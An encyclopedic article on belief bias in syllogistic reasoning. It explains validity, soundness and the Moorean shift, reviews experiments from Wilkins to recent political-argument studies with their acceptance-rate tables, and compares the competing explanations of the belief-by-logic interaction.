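# Belief bias in judging whether an argument is valid

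## Validity, truth and believability

Belief bias is the tendency to judge arguments valid more often when their conclusions are believable than when they are unbelievable, even if the arguments have the same form. People who show it let their view of whether a conclusion is true affect their judgment of whether it follows from the premises, which is a separate question.

Psychologists have reported belief bias since the 1920s, and most modern studies follow the design that Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) used in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. The effect is hard to define precisely because people use everyday phrases such as "a good argument" and "that makes sense" for several different merits that logicians distinguish.

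An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they are supposed to support. A reader can ask whether the conclusion follows from the premises, whether the premises are true, and whether the conclusion is credible given everything else the reader knows. Nearly every combination of answers is possible. The only constraint is that a conclusion that follows from true premises must be true.

### Whether the conclusion follows

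An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. An argument can therefore be valid even if its premises are false.

Most experiments on belief bias use syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion relating three categories. A textbook chapter, *The Categorical Syllogism*, gives a simple valid example: all birds are egg layers, all ducks are birds, so all ducks are egg layers. Each category appears in two of the three statements, and the one the premises share (birds) connects the other two.

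Now compare a syllogism that Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, gave to university students, in the slightly tidied wording of Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*:

- All flowers have petals.
- All roses have petals.
- Therefore, all roses are flowers.

Many people accept this argument as valid, but it is not. According to the premises, flowers and roses both have petals. Roses could therefore be flowers, but they could also be something else with petals. The conclusion is possible given the premises, but validity requires that it be necessary.

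The flaw is hard to see because everyone knows that roses are flowers. A change of content brings it out. Replace the categories with letters and the argument becomes: all A are B; all C are B; therefore, all C are A. Then put in dogs for A, mammals for B and cats for C:

- All dogs are mammals.
- All cats are mammals.
- Therefore, all cats are dogs.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so this form, which the roses argument shares, cannot be valid. In *Vocabulary Describing Arguments*, Pryor recommends a general test, which is to keep the form and look for content that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One such example shows that every argument of that form is invalid. Failing to find one is only weak evidence of validity, since the reader may not have looked hard enough.

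People who accept the roses argument may be reasoning correctly but assuming, without noticing, that only flowers have petals. The conclusion would follow if that were true. Pryor points out that people often leave premises unstated and that readers should become good at supplying them, but he warns that the missing premise is sometimes the contentious part. Here the premise is at least doubtful, and a reader who silently adds it has judged a different argument from the one on the page.

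Stanovich (2012) reports in *The Fundamental Computational Biases of Human Cognition* that about 70 per cent of university students wrongly call a similar argument valid: all living things need water; roses need water; therefore, roses are living things.

Most logicians hold that form alone determines whether an argument is valid, but some arguments are hard to reconcile with this view. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of inferring "he is not married" from "Juan is a bachelor". The conclusion must be true if the premise is, yet the guarantee seems to come from the meaning of "bachelor". Some logicians reply that the argument has an implicit premise, that all bachelors are unmarried. The syllogisms in the experiments don't raise this problem, because the only words whose meanings affect their validity are "all", "some", "no" and "not".

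### Whether the premises are true

Validity is compatible with any amount of falsehood. Another of Markovits and Nantel's syllogisms shows this:

- All mammals walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore, whales walk.

The first premise and the conclusion are false, but the argument is valid because if every mammal walked, and whales were mammals, whales would walk. It has the same form as the argument about ducks.

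The whale argument is not sound. An argument is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true, so a sound argument always has a true conclusion. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion. The roses argument does, although its form is invalid and its first premise is, strictly speaking, false, since the flowers of grasses have no petals. A fault in an argument therefore doesn't show that its conclusion is false, only that this argument gives no good reason to believe it.

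A sound argument can also fail to settle a dispute. Pryor gives two examples. In the first, the premises are that either God exists or 2 + 2 = 5, and that 2 + 2 does not equal 5, and the conclusion is that God exists. The second replaces "God exists" with "God does not exist" throughout. Both arguments are valid, and one of them must be sound, because either God exists or God does not. Yet neither should convince anyone, since the only way to find out which has true premises is to settle whether God exists first. Pryor reserves the word "persuasive" for valid arguments whose premises are plausible, obviously true, or already accepted by the audience.

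The discussion so far concerns deductive arguments, which are meant to establish their conclusions with certainty. Most everyday arguments are meant to give weaker support. If it has not snowed on June 1st in a hundred years, that is a decent reason to expect no snow this June 1st, though the conclusion could still be false. The argument is therefore invalid by the definition above, but it would be odd to count that as a flaw.

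### Whether the conclusion is credible

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks a coin is fair has a credence of 0.5 that it will land heads. Most people's credence that whales walk is very close to 0. People have credences in premises as well as conclusions, and these can differ from person to person and change over time.

Psychologists who study reasoning mostly work with believability, a rougher notion than truth, which is how plausible a conclusion seems on background knowledge alone. They usually measure it by asking separate participants for ratings. Markovits and Nantel, for example, had 37 people rate each conclusion on a scale from −3 (certainly false) to +3 (certainly true). These people took no part in the reasoning task, so their ratings could not reflect how good the argument seemed.

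The phrase "of the same form" matters in the definition of belief bias because a single wrong answer is not enough to show the bias. A student might accept the roses argument because of belief bias, or because its form is confusing, in which case the student would have accepted it whatever the categories were.

To isolate the effect of belief, Markovits and Nantel gave a second group of students the same problems with an unfamiliar subject in each. One problem kept the premise that all flowers have petals, but its second premise concerned "pennes", which the students had no beliefs about, and its conclusion was that pennes are flowers. Each questionnaire had two invalid syllogisms of this form, and the other was about things that have motors and need oil. Students who read about the unfamiliar subjects accepted an average of 0.86 of the two conclusions (43 per cent), while those who read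 about roses and automobiles accepted 1.23 (about 62 per cent).

So the form alone misleads many people, and belief adds to their errors. Across all eight syllogisms in the questionnaire, belief raised the average number of errors from 2.36 to 3.05, but Markovits and Nantel concluded that it could not account for most of the mistakes. An unbelievable conclusion doesn't always mislead people, because some valid forms are so easy that belief has little effect. On the whale argument and another of the same form about cigarettes, the students wrongly rejected an average of only 0.26 of the two valid conclusions, compared with 0.20 for the unfamiliar versions.

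Trippas and colleagues find it notable that belief bias appears with beliefs that are of no particular importance to the people who hold them. Nobody has much at stake in whether roses are flowers, for example. People often reason towards conclusions they want to be true, which psychologists call motivated reasoning, but such wishful thinking does not explain belief bias. Trippas and colleagues add that relying on prior belief is often sensible but does harm when the task is to assess the form of an argument, as it may be in a court of law.

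### Running a valid argument backwards

That a conclusion is incredible can be an excellent reason to reject an argument. Take the whale argument again. Somebody who knows that whales do not walk, and who is sure that whales are mammals, can rearrange it:

- Whales do not walk.
- Whales are mammals.
- Therefore, not all mammals walk.

This argument is also valid, because the original was. If two premises together guarantee a conclusion, and that conclusion is false, then at least one of the premises must be false.

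In what philosophers call a Moorean shift, a person accepts that an argument is valid but rejects a premise because the denial of the conclusion is more credible than the premises taken together. The premises have to be judged together because several that each seem likely can be much less likely to all be true, as probability theory makes precise.

The name comes from the philosopher G. E. Moore, who used the pattern to answer sceptics about knowledge of the external world. The sceptic argues that if P is true, then Q is true, and that P is true, so Q must be true, where Q is the claim that people know nothing of the world outside their minds. Moore kept the conditional, denied Q as a matter of common sense, and concluded that P was false. The website The Gemsbok describes this as replacing the second premise of the sceptic's *modus ponens* argument to make a *modus tollens* argument with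 an opposing conclusion. Other philosophers have since applied the pattern to other topics. McPherson's *Moorean Arguments and Moral Revisionism* examines its use against moral error theory, the view that nothing is really good or wrong, in an argument that starts from what the theory would imply about torturing the innocent.

How much such a reply achieves is open to dispute. The philosopher William G. Lycan says Moore certainly thought his answer to the sceptic was adequate but seemed to waver on whether it was conclusive. One difficulty is that the backward step, from rejecting the conclusion to rejecting a premise, does not by itself identify which premise is false. This is no trouble in the whale example, where "all mammals walk" is obviously the weak premise, but each premise of a clever sceptical argument may look fine on its own. Pryor holds that a philosopher who rejects a conclusion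 is committed to finding either a false premise or a bad inference in the argument for it, and needs to say which it is. A defender of Moore can accept that commitment but deny the need to say which, because a person may have good grounds for thinking that one of the premises is false well before being able to identify it.

Belief bias and the Moorean shift can start from the same knowledge. A student who marks the whale argument invalid because whales do not walk shows belief bias, since that fact has no bearing on whether the argument is valid. Another student might correctly mark the argument valid, then make the Moorean shift by using the same fact to reject a premise and conclude that some mammals do not walk.

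In the laboratory there is a fairly sharp line between doubting a premise and judging an argument invalid. Markovits and Nantel told their students to suppose that all the premises were true and to circle "yes" only if the conclusion followed unequivocally, which made doubts about a premise irrelevant. Outside the laboratory nobody gives such instructions, and a person who recoils from a conclusion may not know whether they doubt a premise or the reasoning. Someone who says "one of the premises must be wrong" may be responding reasonably to a valid argument with an absurd conclusion, or may never have checked whether the argument was valid. A welcome conclusion gives the reader no prompt to check anything, so an invalid argument like the one about roses can be accepted. This raises the question of when a conclusion's implausibility properly counts against an argument and when it distorts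 the judgement of validity.

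## The experiments that established the effect

To show that belief distorts judgements of validity, an experimenter has to rule out other causes of wrong answers, such as misreading the premises, misunderstanding the question or being confused by the argument's form. The early studies did little to rule these out, and as late as 1980 psychologists could reasonably suspect that belief bias was a by-product of misreading.

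### Early studies and the conversion model

In 1928 Wilkins gave students four tests of twenty syllogisms, with roughly similar forms but different subject matter. The tests used familiar things, letters, strange or invented words such as "zygatropes", and what Wilkins called suggestive material, with premises such as "all metal is wet". She concluded that the familiar syllogisms were easier than the suggestive ones. Parrott (1967), in *The Effects of Premise Content on Accuracy and Solution Time*, objects that Wilkins relied on her own opinion of what was suggestive, did not match the forms exactly and did little statistical analysis.

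Later researchers came closer to the modern question but left other gaps. Janis and Frick found in 1943 that graduate students were more likely to miss the flaw in an invalid argument if they agreed with its conclusion. Lefford reported in 1946 that students reasoned worse about emotional topics than about neutral ones. But when Parrott had people rate Lefford's premises, they judged the emotional ones less true, so the errors could have come from falsehood instead of emotion. In 1956, Henle and Michael measured students' attitudes, which earlier researchers had only assumed, and found that the attitudes did not explain the mistakes. They suspected that many students had misunderstood the task, and accuracy improved when they gave fuller instructions.

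Wallace (1970), in *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence*, reviewed this literature and found some evidence that people's assumptions about whether a conclusion is true affect whether they judge the argument valid, but no good evidence that emotion has a separate effect. Evans and colleagues add that some of the early researchers asked the same people to rate believability and validity in one session, so one rating could have influenced the other.

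The most developed challenge came from Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980), in *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*. On their account, people reason logically but from premises they have misread. They give this example:

- All Russians are Bolsheviks.
- Some Bolsheviks are undemocratic people.
- Therefore, some undemocratic people are Russian.

The argument is invalid, because the undemocratic Bolsheviks might all be non-Russians. But if a reader takes "All Russians are Bolsheviks" to mean that all Bolsheviks are Russians as well, then the undemocratic Bolsheviks must be Russians, and the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this misreading "conversion", because it turns "All A are B" into "All B are A".

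Conversion, which means reading "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A", could produce something that looks like belief bias because people do not convert every premise. When they hear that all horses are animals, they do not infer that all animals are horses, because they know that is false. Their knowledge of a subject therefore affects how they read the premises, so they can judge arguments of the same form differently without relying on whether they believe the conclusion.

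Revlin and colleagues tested the idea on 26 students, who estimated how much various social groups overlapped and also solved syllogisms about those groups. The syllogisms had controversial premises and bland conclusions. When the model took account of which premises each student was likely to convert, it correctly predicted 80 per cent of the students' answers.

They then gave another 25 students problems on which conversion could not make a wrong answer look right, so any remaining effect of belief would need a different explanation. Students still did better when logic and belief agreed, choosing the correct answer 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 66 per cent when they conflicted. The researchers thought this effect was limited. On the valid conflict problems, they traced 72 per cent of the errors that favoured belief to five students who had picked the same kind of answer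 even when it was unbelievable.

Evans and colleagues replied that the test was too weak. In one of Revlin's conflict problems, no U.S. governors belong to the Harem Club but some Arabian sheiks do. Belief was supposed to favor the answer that no Arabian sheiks are U.S. governors. But the valid answer, that some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors, is also true, so a student could choose it without going against any belief. In addition, most of the problems were valid, and an earlier study by Kaufman and Goldstein had suggested that belief has more influence on invalid ones.

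### Cigarettes, police dogs and millionaires

In their own experiments, Evans and colleagues showed people one conclusion at a time and asked whether it followed. They arranged the materials so that two pairs of premises and two conclusions gave all four combinations of validity and believability. The problems about cigarettes were these:

| | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
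| Valid, unbelievable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |
| Invalid, believable | No addictive things are inexpensive. Some cigarettes are inexpensive. | Some addictive things are not cigarettes. |
| Invalid, unbelievable | No cigarettes are inexpensive. Some addictive things are inexpensive. | Some cigarettes are not addictive. |

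In the valid but unbelievable argument, some cigarettes are cheap and nothing addictive is cheap, so the cheap cigarettes cannot be addictive. The invalid but believable argument has the same premises, but its conclusion, that some addictive things are not cigarettes, would be false if every addictive thing were an expensive cigarette. People who know that heroin exists will find that possibility absurd, but the premises do not exclude it.

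To check that the conclusions differed in believability, the researchers had 32 other people rate them from 1 (completely unbelievable) to 7 (completely believable). "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" scored 6.25 and "Some cigarettes are not addictive" scored 2.81. Across the four topics in the first experiment, the believable conclusions averaged about 6.1, close to the top of the scale, and the unbelievable ones averaged about 3.1, only about a point below the middle. One conclusion classed as unbelievable, that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional, scored 3.81, which is almost neutral.

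In the first experiment, 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic each solved four problems, one from each row of the table and each on a different topic. The premises appeared in a passage of about 80 words written like a newspaper article. The passage about police dogs, for instance, placed "No highly trained dogs are vicious" and "Some police dogs are vicious" among remarks about guard dogs and public concern. Participants were told to assume that everything in the passage was true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

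The design controlled for conversion by using only premises that mean the same when reversed. If no cigarettes are inexpensive, then nothing inexpensive is a cigarette, and if some addictive things are inexpensive, then some inexpensive things are addictive. A student who reversed these premises would make no mistake, so Revlin's model predicted that belief would have no effect.

Another worry was the atmosphere effect, a supposed tendency to accept conclusions that sound like the premises. People given a negative premise and a premise containing "some" would lean towards a conclusion of the form "Some ... are not ...". Every conclusion in the experiments had this form, so any such tendency would have raised acceptance equally in all four conditions.

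In the first experiment, the valid and invalid conclusions mentioned the categories in opposite orders. This could have affected the results, because people may prefer conclusions in one order, a preference known as figural bias. The second experiment, with 64 students, used both orders for valid and invalid problems, and there was no significant difference between the orders. It also tested whether the newspaper passages had distracted people from the premises. One group of 16 saw only the premises, and another saw the passages but did not have to explain its answers. Both showed the same pattern as the other groups.

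In the earlier experiments, "some" had applied to the same category in the premises and the conclusion in the valid problems but not in the invalid ones, so people could have appeared logical just by matching words. In the third experiment, 32 students solved eight problems each, half of them in a rearranged form that made such matching impossible. The results for the two forms were nearly identical. In response to Henle's suspicion that people who seem to reason badly have not accepted the task, the researchers also strengthened the instructions, telling students to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage.

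The percentages of people who accepted each kind of argument as valid were as follows.

| | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 people) | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| Experiment 2 (64 people) | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| Experiment 3 (32 people) | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |
| Pooled (120 people) | 89 | 56 | 71 | 10 |

The bottom row, which writers on the subject often quote without saying where it comes from, is an average of the experiments weighted by number of participants. For valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, it is (24 × 46 + 64 × 62 + 32 × 53) ÷ 120 = 56.4.

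Belief had a large effect in every experiment. In the bottom row, averaged over valid and invalid problems, acceptance was 80 per cent for believable conclusions and 33 per cent for unbelievable ones. Validity had a smaller effect, with people accepting about 72 per cent of valid arguments and 40 per cent of invalid ones. Easier syllogisms or less obvious conclusions would have changed the relative size of the two effects, so these figures don't show that belief is generally stronger than logic.

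The belief-by-logic interaction is the finding that believability changes acceptance rates more for invalid arguments than for valid ones. In the pooled figures, believability raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments (89 minus 56) and by 61 for invalid ones (71 minus 10), so the interaction is 28 points. It was statistically significant in the first two experiments. In the third it was in the same direction but narrowly missed significance (p = .067), and Evans and colleagues suggest that the stricter instructions may have weakened it. Psychologists have since proposed several explanations of the interaction, and some doubt that a difference between percentages measures it fairly.

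In these experiments, about half the people (46, 62 and 53 per cent) accepted valid arguments whose conclusions they disbelieved, although popular summaries often say that people reject such arguments. The more common error was accepting an invalid argument with a believable conclusion, which 71 per cent did.

In the third experiment, every student judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Of the 16 who accepted one of these arguments, 9 accepted the other, and of the 16 who rejected it, 8 accepted the other. A student's answer to one problem therefore barely helped predict their answer to the other. The students did not divide neatly into those who followed logic and those who followed belief, and the researchers concluded that the two compete within each person.

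A reviewer of the paper objected that odd premises might have put people off before they considered the conclusion. A valid argument with a false conclusion must have a false premise, so arguments with unbelievable conclusions tend to have odd premises. The researchers answered by drawing on what the students had said while they worked.

### What people said while reasoning

Some students explained each answer after giving it, and others thought aloud as they worked. On the valid problems with unbelievable conclusions, students who mentioned both premises accepted the conclusion 79 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for students who did not. Students who did not mention both premises were also more likely to bring in irrelevant information.

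For the 48 students who thought aloud, Evans and colleagues could also see the order in which they took things up. In about 40 per cent of cases a student mentioned the conclusion and neither premise. In most of the others, students either began with the conclusion and went on to at least one premise, or went from the premises to the conclusion. On the conflict problems, the percentage of answers that sided with belief depended on this order:

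| Order of mention | Rejected a valid, unbelievable argument | Accepted an invalid, believable argument |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion only | 70 | 73 |
| Conclusion, then premises | 48 | 78 |
| Premises, then conclusion | 30 | 54 |

Students who began with the premises did best, but they still accepted more than half of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions, so belief bias is not just a failure to look at the premises. The table is also relevant to the reviewer's worry about odd premises. Students who began with the premises accepted 70 per cent of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. If odd premises had been the main problem, these students should have had the most difficulty with those arguments.

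The records may not show how people reasoned, because people may invent reasons for an answer they have already reached. A student who has said "yes" has a motive to cite the premises, but one who has said "no" to a valid argument cannot easily cite them in support. Wason and Evans had reported such rationalising on a different reasoning task in 1975. Evans and colleagues concluded that the records partly reflected rationalisation and partly showed how people had reasoned.

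Some of the remarks are hard to explain as rationalisation. In the second experiment, only six of the students who gave explanations accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion, an answer that went against both logic and belief. All six referred to both premises and none brought in irrelevant information. They had apparently ignored their beliefs, reasoned from the premises and made a logical mistake.

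If the conclusion draws people away from the premises, belief should matter less when they aren't given one. In *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, Morley, Evans and Handley found belief bias when people evaluated a given conclusion but not when they produced their own.

### Accepting too much or rejecting too much

The 1983 experiments compared believable conclusions with unbelievable ones and had no neutral condition. They therefore could not show whether people accept too many believable conclusions, reject too many unbelievable ones, or do both.

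Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, added abstract or neutral conclusions for comparison. In three experiments, people were markedly more likely to reject unbelievable conclusions than neutral ones on every kind of syllogism tested. This held when they were asked only whether a conclusion was possible given the premises, an easier standard to meet than necessity. The researchers also found significant evidence that people accept believable conclusions more readily than neutral ones.

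Markovits and Nantel's results, described earlier, suggest the opposite. Believable conclusions clearly raised acceptance of the invalid arguments about roses and automobiles, while unbelievable conclusions did little to reduce acceptance of the easy valid arguments about whales and cigarettes.

The two sets of results are compatible because the acceptance rate for the neutral version of an argument limits how much belief can raise or lower acceptance. If nine people in ten accept the neutral version, a believable conclusion can persuade at most one more, while an unbelievable conclusion could lead all nine to reject the argument. An invalid argument that few people accept in its neutral version leaves more room for over-acceptance. So both errors occur, and their balance depends partly on which syllogisms the experimenter picks.

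### Later replications

Keller, Hazelaar and colleagues (2023) included a large test of the ordinary effect in *Political ideology and environmentalism impair logical reasoning*. They gave 439 U.S. residents syllogisms with plainly true or plainly false conclusions, such as that all steel hammers are hard or that all steel hammers are soft. The premises linked familiar categories through made-up words, as in "All arns are colorful" and "All tropical birds are arns". Participants had no beliefs about arns, so they had no grounds to doubt either premise on its own. This largely removes the problem of odd premises that the reviewer of the 1983 paper had raised.

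People accepted 92 per cent of the valid arguments with true conclusions and 74 per cent of those with false ones. For invalid arguments the figures were 60 and 33 per cent. Belief again made a bigger difference for invalid arguments (27 points) than for valid ones (18 points), but both differences were much smaller than in 1983. Validity also had more influence than in 1983. These people accepted valid arguments with false conclusions more often than invalid arguments with true ones, whereas the earlier participants did the opposite. A smaller study in the same paper, with 192 people, showed a similar pattern but provides weaker support, because the test of whether a true conclusion had opposite effects on accuracy for valid and invalid arguments was not statistically significant.

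Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, gave 157 participants conflict problems, in which validity and believability point to opposite answers. Participants were less accurate and slower on these problems.

### Political arguments

Many people care about political issues such as abortion and gun control, but hardly anyone cares whether steel hammers are soft. Political arguments also let an experimenter test both believable and unbelievable conclusions with the same argument, because liberals often believe conclusions that conservatives disbelieve, and vice versa.

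Gampa, Wojcik and colleagues (2019), in *(Ideo)Logical Reasoning*, tested for belief bias in political arguments in three studies. The first had 924 participants, all visitors to a psychology website, who were told to assume that the premises were true and judge whether each of 16 arguments was valid. Half of the arguments were valid. Eight had conclusions that suited liberals, such as "Abortion is not murder", and eight had conclusions that suited conservatives, such as "Tax increases harm the economy".

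The participants judged 73 per cent of the arguments correctly, and their mistakes were related to their politics. The more conservative they were, the more likely they were to call arguments with conservative conclusions valid, and the less likely they were to do so for liberal ones. The odds ratio for this effect was 1.49, where 1 would mean that the match between a person's politics and the conclusion made no difference. Participants also paid attention to logic, and the odds that they would call an argument valid were 8.59 times as high if it was valid.

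The other two studies put the arguments into more conversational language. In one argument, a judge believes that people have the right to kill any living thing that is not a person. She also believes that a fetus is a person, and she concludes that nobody has the right to kill a fetus. The argument is invalid because her first belief covers only living things that are not persons, so it doesn't settle whether anyone has the right to kill a person. A reader who opposes abortion may agree with the conclusion and not notice that it doesn't follow.

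These arguments were much harder. In the second study, 1,489 people who had just had brief training in logic judged 53 per cent of them correctly. In the third, a nationally representative sample of 1,109 liberals and conservatives judged 56 per cent correctly. Guessing would have given 50 per cent. Politics affected the judgements in both studies, but in the third the effect was weaker and was clear only for arguments with conservative conclusions. Gampa and colleagues describe the effects overall as modest but persistent. They also warn that their arguments were probably not equally divisive for both sides, so the results cannot show whether liberals or conservatives are more biased.

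Calvillo, Swan and Rutchick (2019) also found this pattern in *Ideologically Motivated Reasoning with Political Arguments*. Among 414 people, both liberals and conservatives were more likely to judge a conclusion valid when it matched their politics. In a 2020 paper summarised by Keller and colleagues, Calvillo's group also measured cognitive reflection, the tendency to override a gut response by thinking harder. People who scored higher on it reasoned better in general, but their politics affected their answers just as much.

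Keller and colleagues asked people about their politics several days before the reasoning task, to make them less likely to connect the two. One invalid argument was that all enrichments to the U.S. are vefs and all vefs are immigrants, so all immigrants are an enrichment to the U.S. In their largest study, people at the two ends of the political scale accepted the following percentages of arguments as valid.

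| | Valid, own side | Valid, other side | Invalid, own side | Invalid, other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very liberal (43 people) | 87 | 74 | 60 | 48 |
| Very conservative (39 people) | 91 | 74 | 60 | 41 |

The groups are small, so the figures are rough, but politics made about as much difference for valid arguments as for invalid ones (13 and 12 points among the very liberal, 17 and 19 among the very conservative). The belief-by-logic interaction found in 1983 is hardly visible here. Gampa and colleagues also found no sign in any of their three studies that politics affected judgements of valid and invalid arguments differently. The interaction may therefore be less general than belief bias itself.

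Strong feelings also do not seem to make the bias especially large. In the same study by Keller and colleagues, the difference between true and false conclusions about things like hammers was 18 points for valid arguments and 27 for invalid ones, somewhat larger than the effect of political views even among committed partisans. The comparison is not quite fair, because everyone knows that steel hammers are hard, while a liberal may find a conservative conclusion wrong without finding it absurd.

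## Explanations of why belief matters more for invalid arguments

In the 1983 experiments, believability made nearly twice as much difference for invalid arguments as for valid ones. An explanation has to account for the effect on both kinds of argument. Psychologists have proposed several, which differ mainly over whether belief influences people before they reason, while they are reasoning, or after they have tried to reason and failed.

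The explanations are easiest to compare on the two invalid arguments about cigarettes. The believable argument has the premises that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and it concludes that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The unbelievable argument swaps "addictive things" and "cigarettes". Its premises are that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, and it concludes that some cigarettes are not addictive. Those premises allow every cigarette to be addictive, since the inexpensive addictive things might be something else, such as beer.

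### Selective scrutiny

The simplest account is that people check an argument only if they doubt its conclusion. A reader who sees "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" knows it is true and answers "valid" without working through the premises. "Some cigarettes are not addictive" looks false, so the reader goes back to the premises and may notice that the conclusion doesn't follow. Evans and colleagues suggested this in 1983 and compared it to Lord, Lepper and Ross's finding that people accept research at face value if they agree with its conclusions but criticise the methods if they disagree.

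If people never check believable conclusions, they should accept them equally often whether or not the conclusions follow from the premises. In the first 1983 experiment they did, accepting 92 per cent of both the valid and the invalid ones. But in the other two experiments, people accepted more of the valid ones, by 20 and 24 percentage points, so they must have been paying some attention to the premises.

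The students who thought aloud provided another test of selective scrutiny. If that account were right, those who began with the conclusion should have gone on to the premises more often when they found the conclusion unbelievable. Of the records for unbelievable conclusions, 31 per cent ran from the conclusion to the premises, compared with 27 per cent for believable ones, and Evans and colleagues judged this difference too small to explain the interaction. Selective scrutiny also does not explain why, among students who did mention the premises, belief had more influence on the invalid conflict problems than on the valid ones.

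Neutral conclusions cause the account further trouble. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective Confidence and the Belief Bias Effect in Syllogistic Reasoning*, gave 60 psychology students arguments with believable conclusions ("Some animals are not cats"), unbelievable ones ("Some kings are not men") and neutral ones ("Some artists are not beekeepers"). The students accepted these percentages as valid:

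| | Believable | Neutral | Unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 72 | 80 | 63 |
| Invalid | 65 | 58 | 32 |

Overall, participants accepted neutral conclusions about as often as believable ones. Evans and Pollard had found something similar in 1990 and proposed revising the explanation so that people check a conclusion only if it seems false and accept all others. But then people would not check neutral conclusions either, so validity should not affect how often they accept them, yet it changed the acceptance rate by 22 points.

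These results also count against another explanation Evans and colleagues had considered, that the interaction came from their choice of materials. Their unbelievable conclusions were only mildly unbelievable, so believable conclusions might have encouraged acceptance more than unbelievable ones encouraged rejection. Quayle and Ball used conclusions that were false by definition and still found the interaction. Believability made a difference of 9 points for valid arguments and 33 for invalid ones.

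### Misinterpreted necessity

Evans and colleagues also suggested that people reason about every argument but don't fully understand what validity requires. On this account, a reader of either cigarette argument works out that the conclusion could be true or false given the premises, which is reason enough to reject the argument. A reader who doesn't realize this relies on belief instead, accepting the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes and rejecting the conclusion that some cigarettes are not addictive. Belief would matter less for valid arguments because their premises guarantee the conclusion.

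This explanation and selective scrutiny make different predictions about invalid arguments whose premises rule out the conclusion. Suppose that all mammals walk and that whales are mammals, and someone concludes that no whales walk. The conclusion is true, but the premises rule it out. Psychologists call such a conclusion determinately invalid, and one that is possible but not necessary, as in the cigarette arguments, indeterminately invalid. If people rely on belief only when the premises leave the conclusion undecided, the interaction should disappear when all the invalid conclusions are determinately invalid. Selective scrutiny predicts that it would remain, since people would accept "no whales walk" without looking at the premises.

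Newstead, Pollard and colleagues ran this test in two experiments (*The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, 1992), and the interaction disappeared. This is strong evidence against selective scrutiny.

Quayle and Ball point out that misinterpreted necessity doesn't explain why belief also affects valid arguments, where the conclusion must be true if the premises are. The account also suggests that explaining necessity more fully should reduce belief bias, but the results have been inconsistent. In one experiment in *Debiasing by instruction*, the bias persisted despite fuller instructions.

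### Mental models

A version of mental models theory, which the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird and his colleagues developed, also predicts the disappearance of the interaction. In this theory, people reason by imagining a situation in which the premises are true, called a model, and checking whether the conclusion is true in it. To be certain that an argument is valid, they then have to look for counterexamples, which are other models in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

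Oakhill and Johnson-Laird applied this to belief bias in 1985. Given the believable cigarette argument, a reader might imagine some cheap cigarettes and, separately, some expensive addictive things that are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true in this model and the reader already believes it, so they accept it without looking for another model. Given the unbelievable argument, the reader might first imagine some cheap addictive things and, separately, some expensive cigarettes that are not addictive. The conclusion is true in this model too, but the reader finds it implausible and keeps looking. They soon think of a model in which the expensive cigarettes are also addictive, and reject the argument.

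People who reason in this way may understand necessity, but they stop building models too early. Because they always build at least one model, they should still reject "no whales walk", which is false in every model of its premises.

Mental models theory distinguishes one-model problems, such as the argument that ducks are egg layers, from multiple-model problems, such as the cigarette arguments. Belief should affect only the search for further models, so the interaction should appear only in multiple-model problems. Newstead and colleagues designed a third experiment to test this account against misinterpreted necessity. The result favoured mental models, as did two follow-up experiments. Newstead and colleagues concluded that people try to build a model of the premises but fail to build alternatives if a believable conclusion fits the first one.

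The theory predicts that belief should have no effect when there is only one model, but Oakhill, Johnson-Laird and Garnham found in 1989 that it did. To explain this, defenders of the theory added a filter that screens out unbelievable conclusions after people have reached them. Quayle and Ball regard the filter as ad hoc, and *Can any ostrich fly?*, a study of British and Italian participants, provides some evidence against it. The study assumes that someone who filters out a conclusion should answer that there is no valid conclusion. But when participants made mistakes on one-model problems, they typically gave a conclusion that did not follow.

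### Metacognitive uncertainty

Quayle and Ball kept mental models but changed the role of belief. They proposed that people try to reason through every argument, and judge it by belief when they run out of working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) and cannot tell whether the conclusion follows. The account is called metacognitive because it depends on people's sense of how well they are reasoning.

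Valid arguments are less likely to produce this uncertainty. If no cigarettes are inexpensive and some addictive things are inexpensive, those addictive things cannot be cigarettes. A reader who sees this can be sure of the answer after one model. For the invalid cigarette arguments, the reader has to build further models to see that the conclusion might be false. This is equally difficult for both versions, but a reader who gets lost accepts the believable conclusion and rejects the unbelievable one.

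This explanation resembles misinterpreted necessity, but the problem comes from limited capacity rather than a misunderstanding. So it can explain why belief affects some judgements of valid arguments, since people can lose track of those too.

The account predicts that people should be more confident in their answers to valid arguments than to invalid ones, even when the conclusion is believable. Selective scrutiny and the mental models account predict no such difference for believable conclusions, because people accept them before validity can affect their answers. To test this, Quayle and Ball had their 60 students rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 6. The average was 4.24 for valid arguments and 4.01 for invalid ones. For believable conclusions alone, it was 4.15 and 3.90. Believability had no significant effect on confidence.

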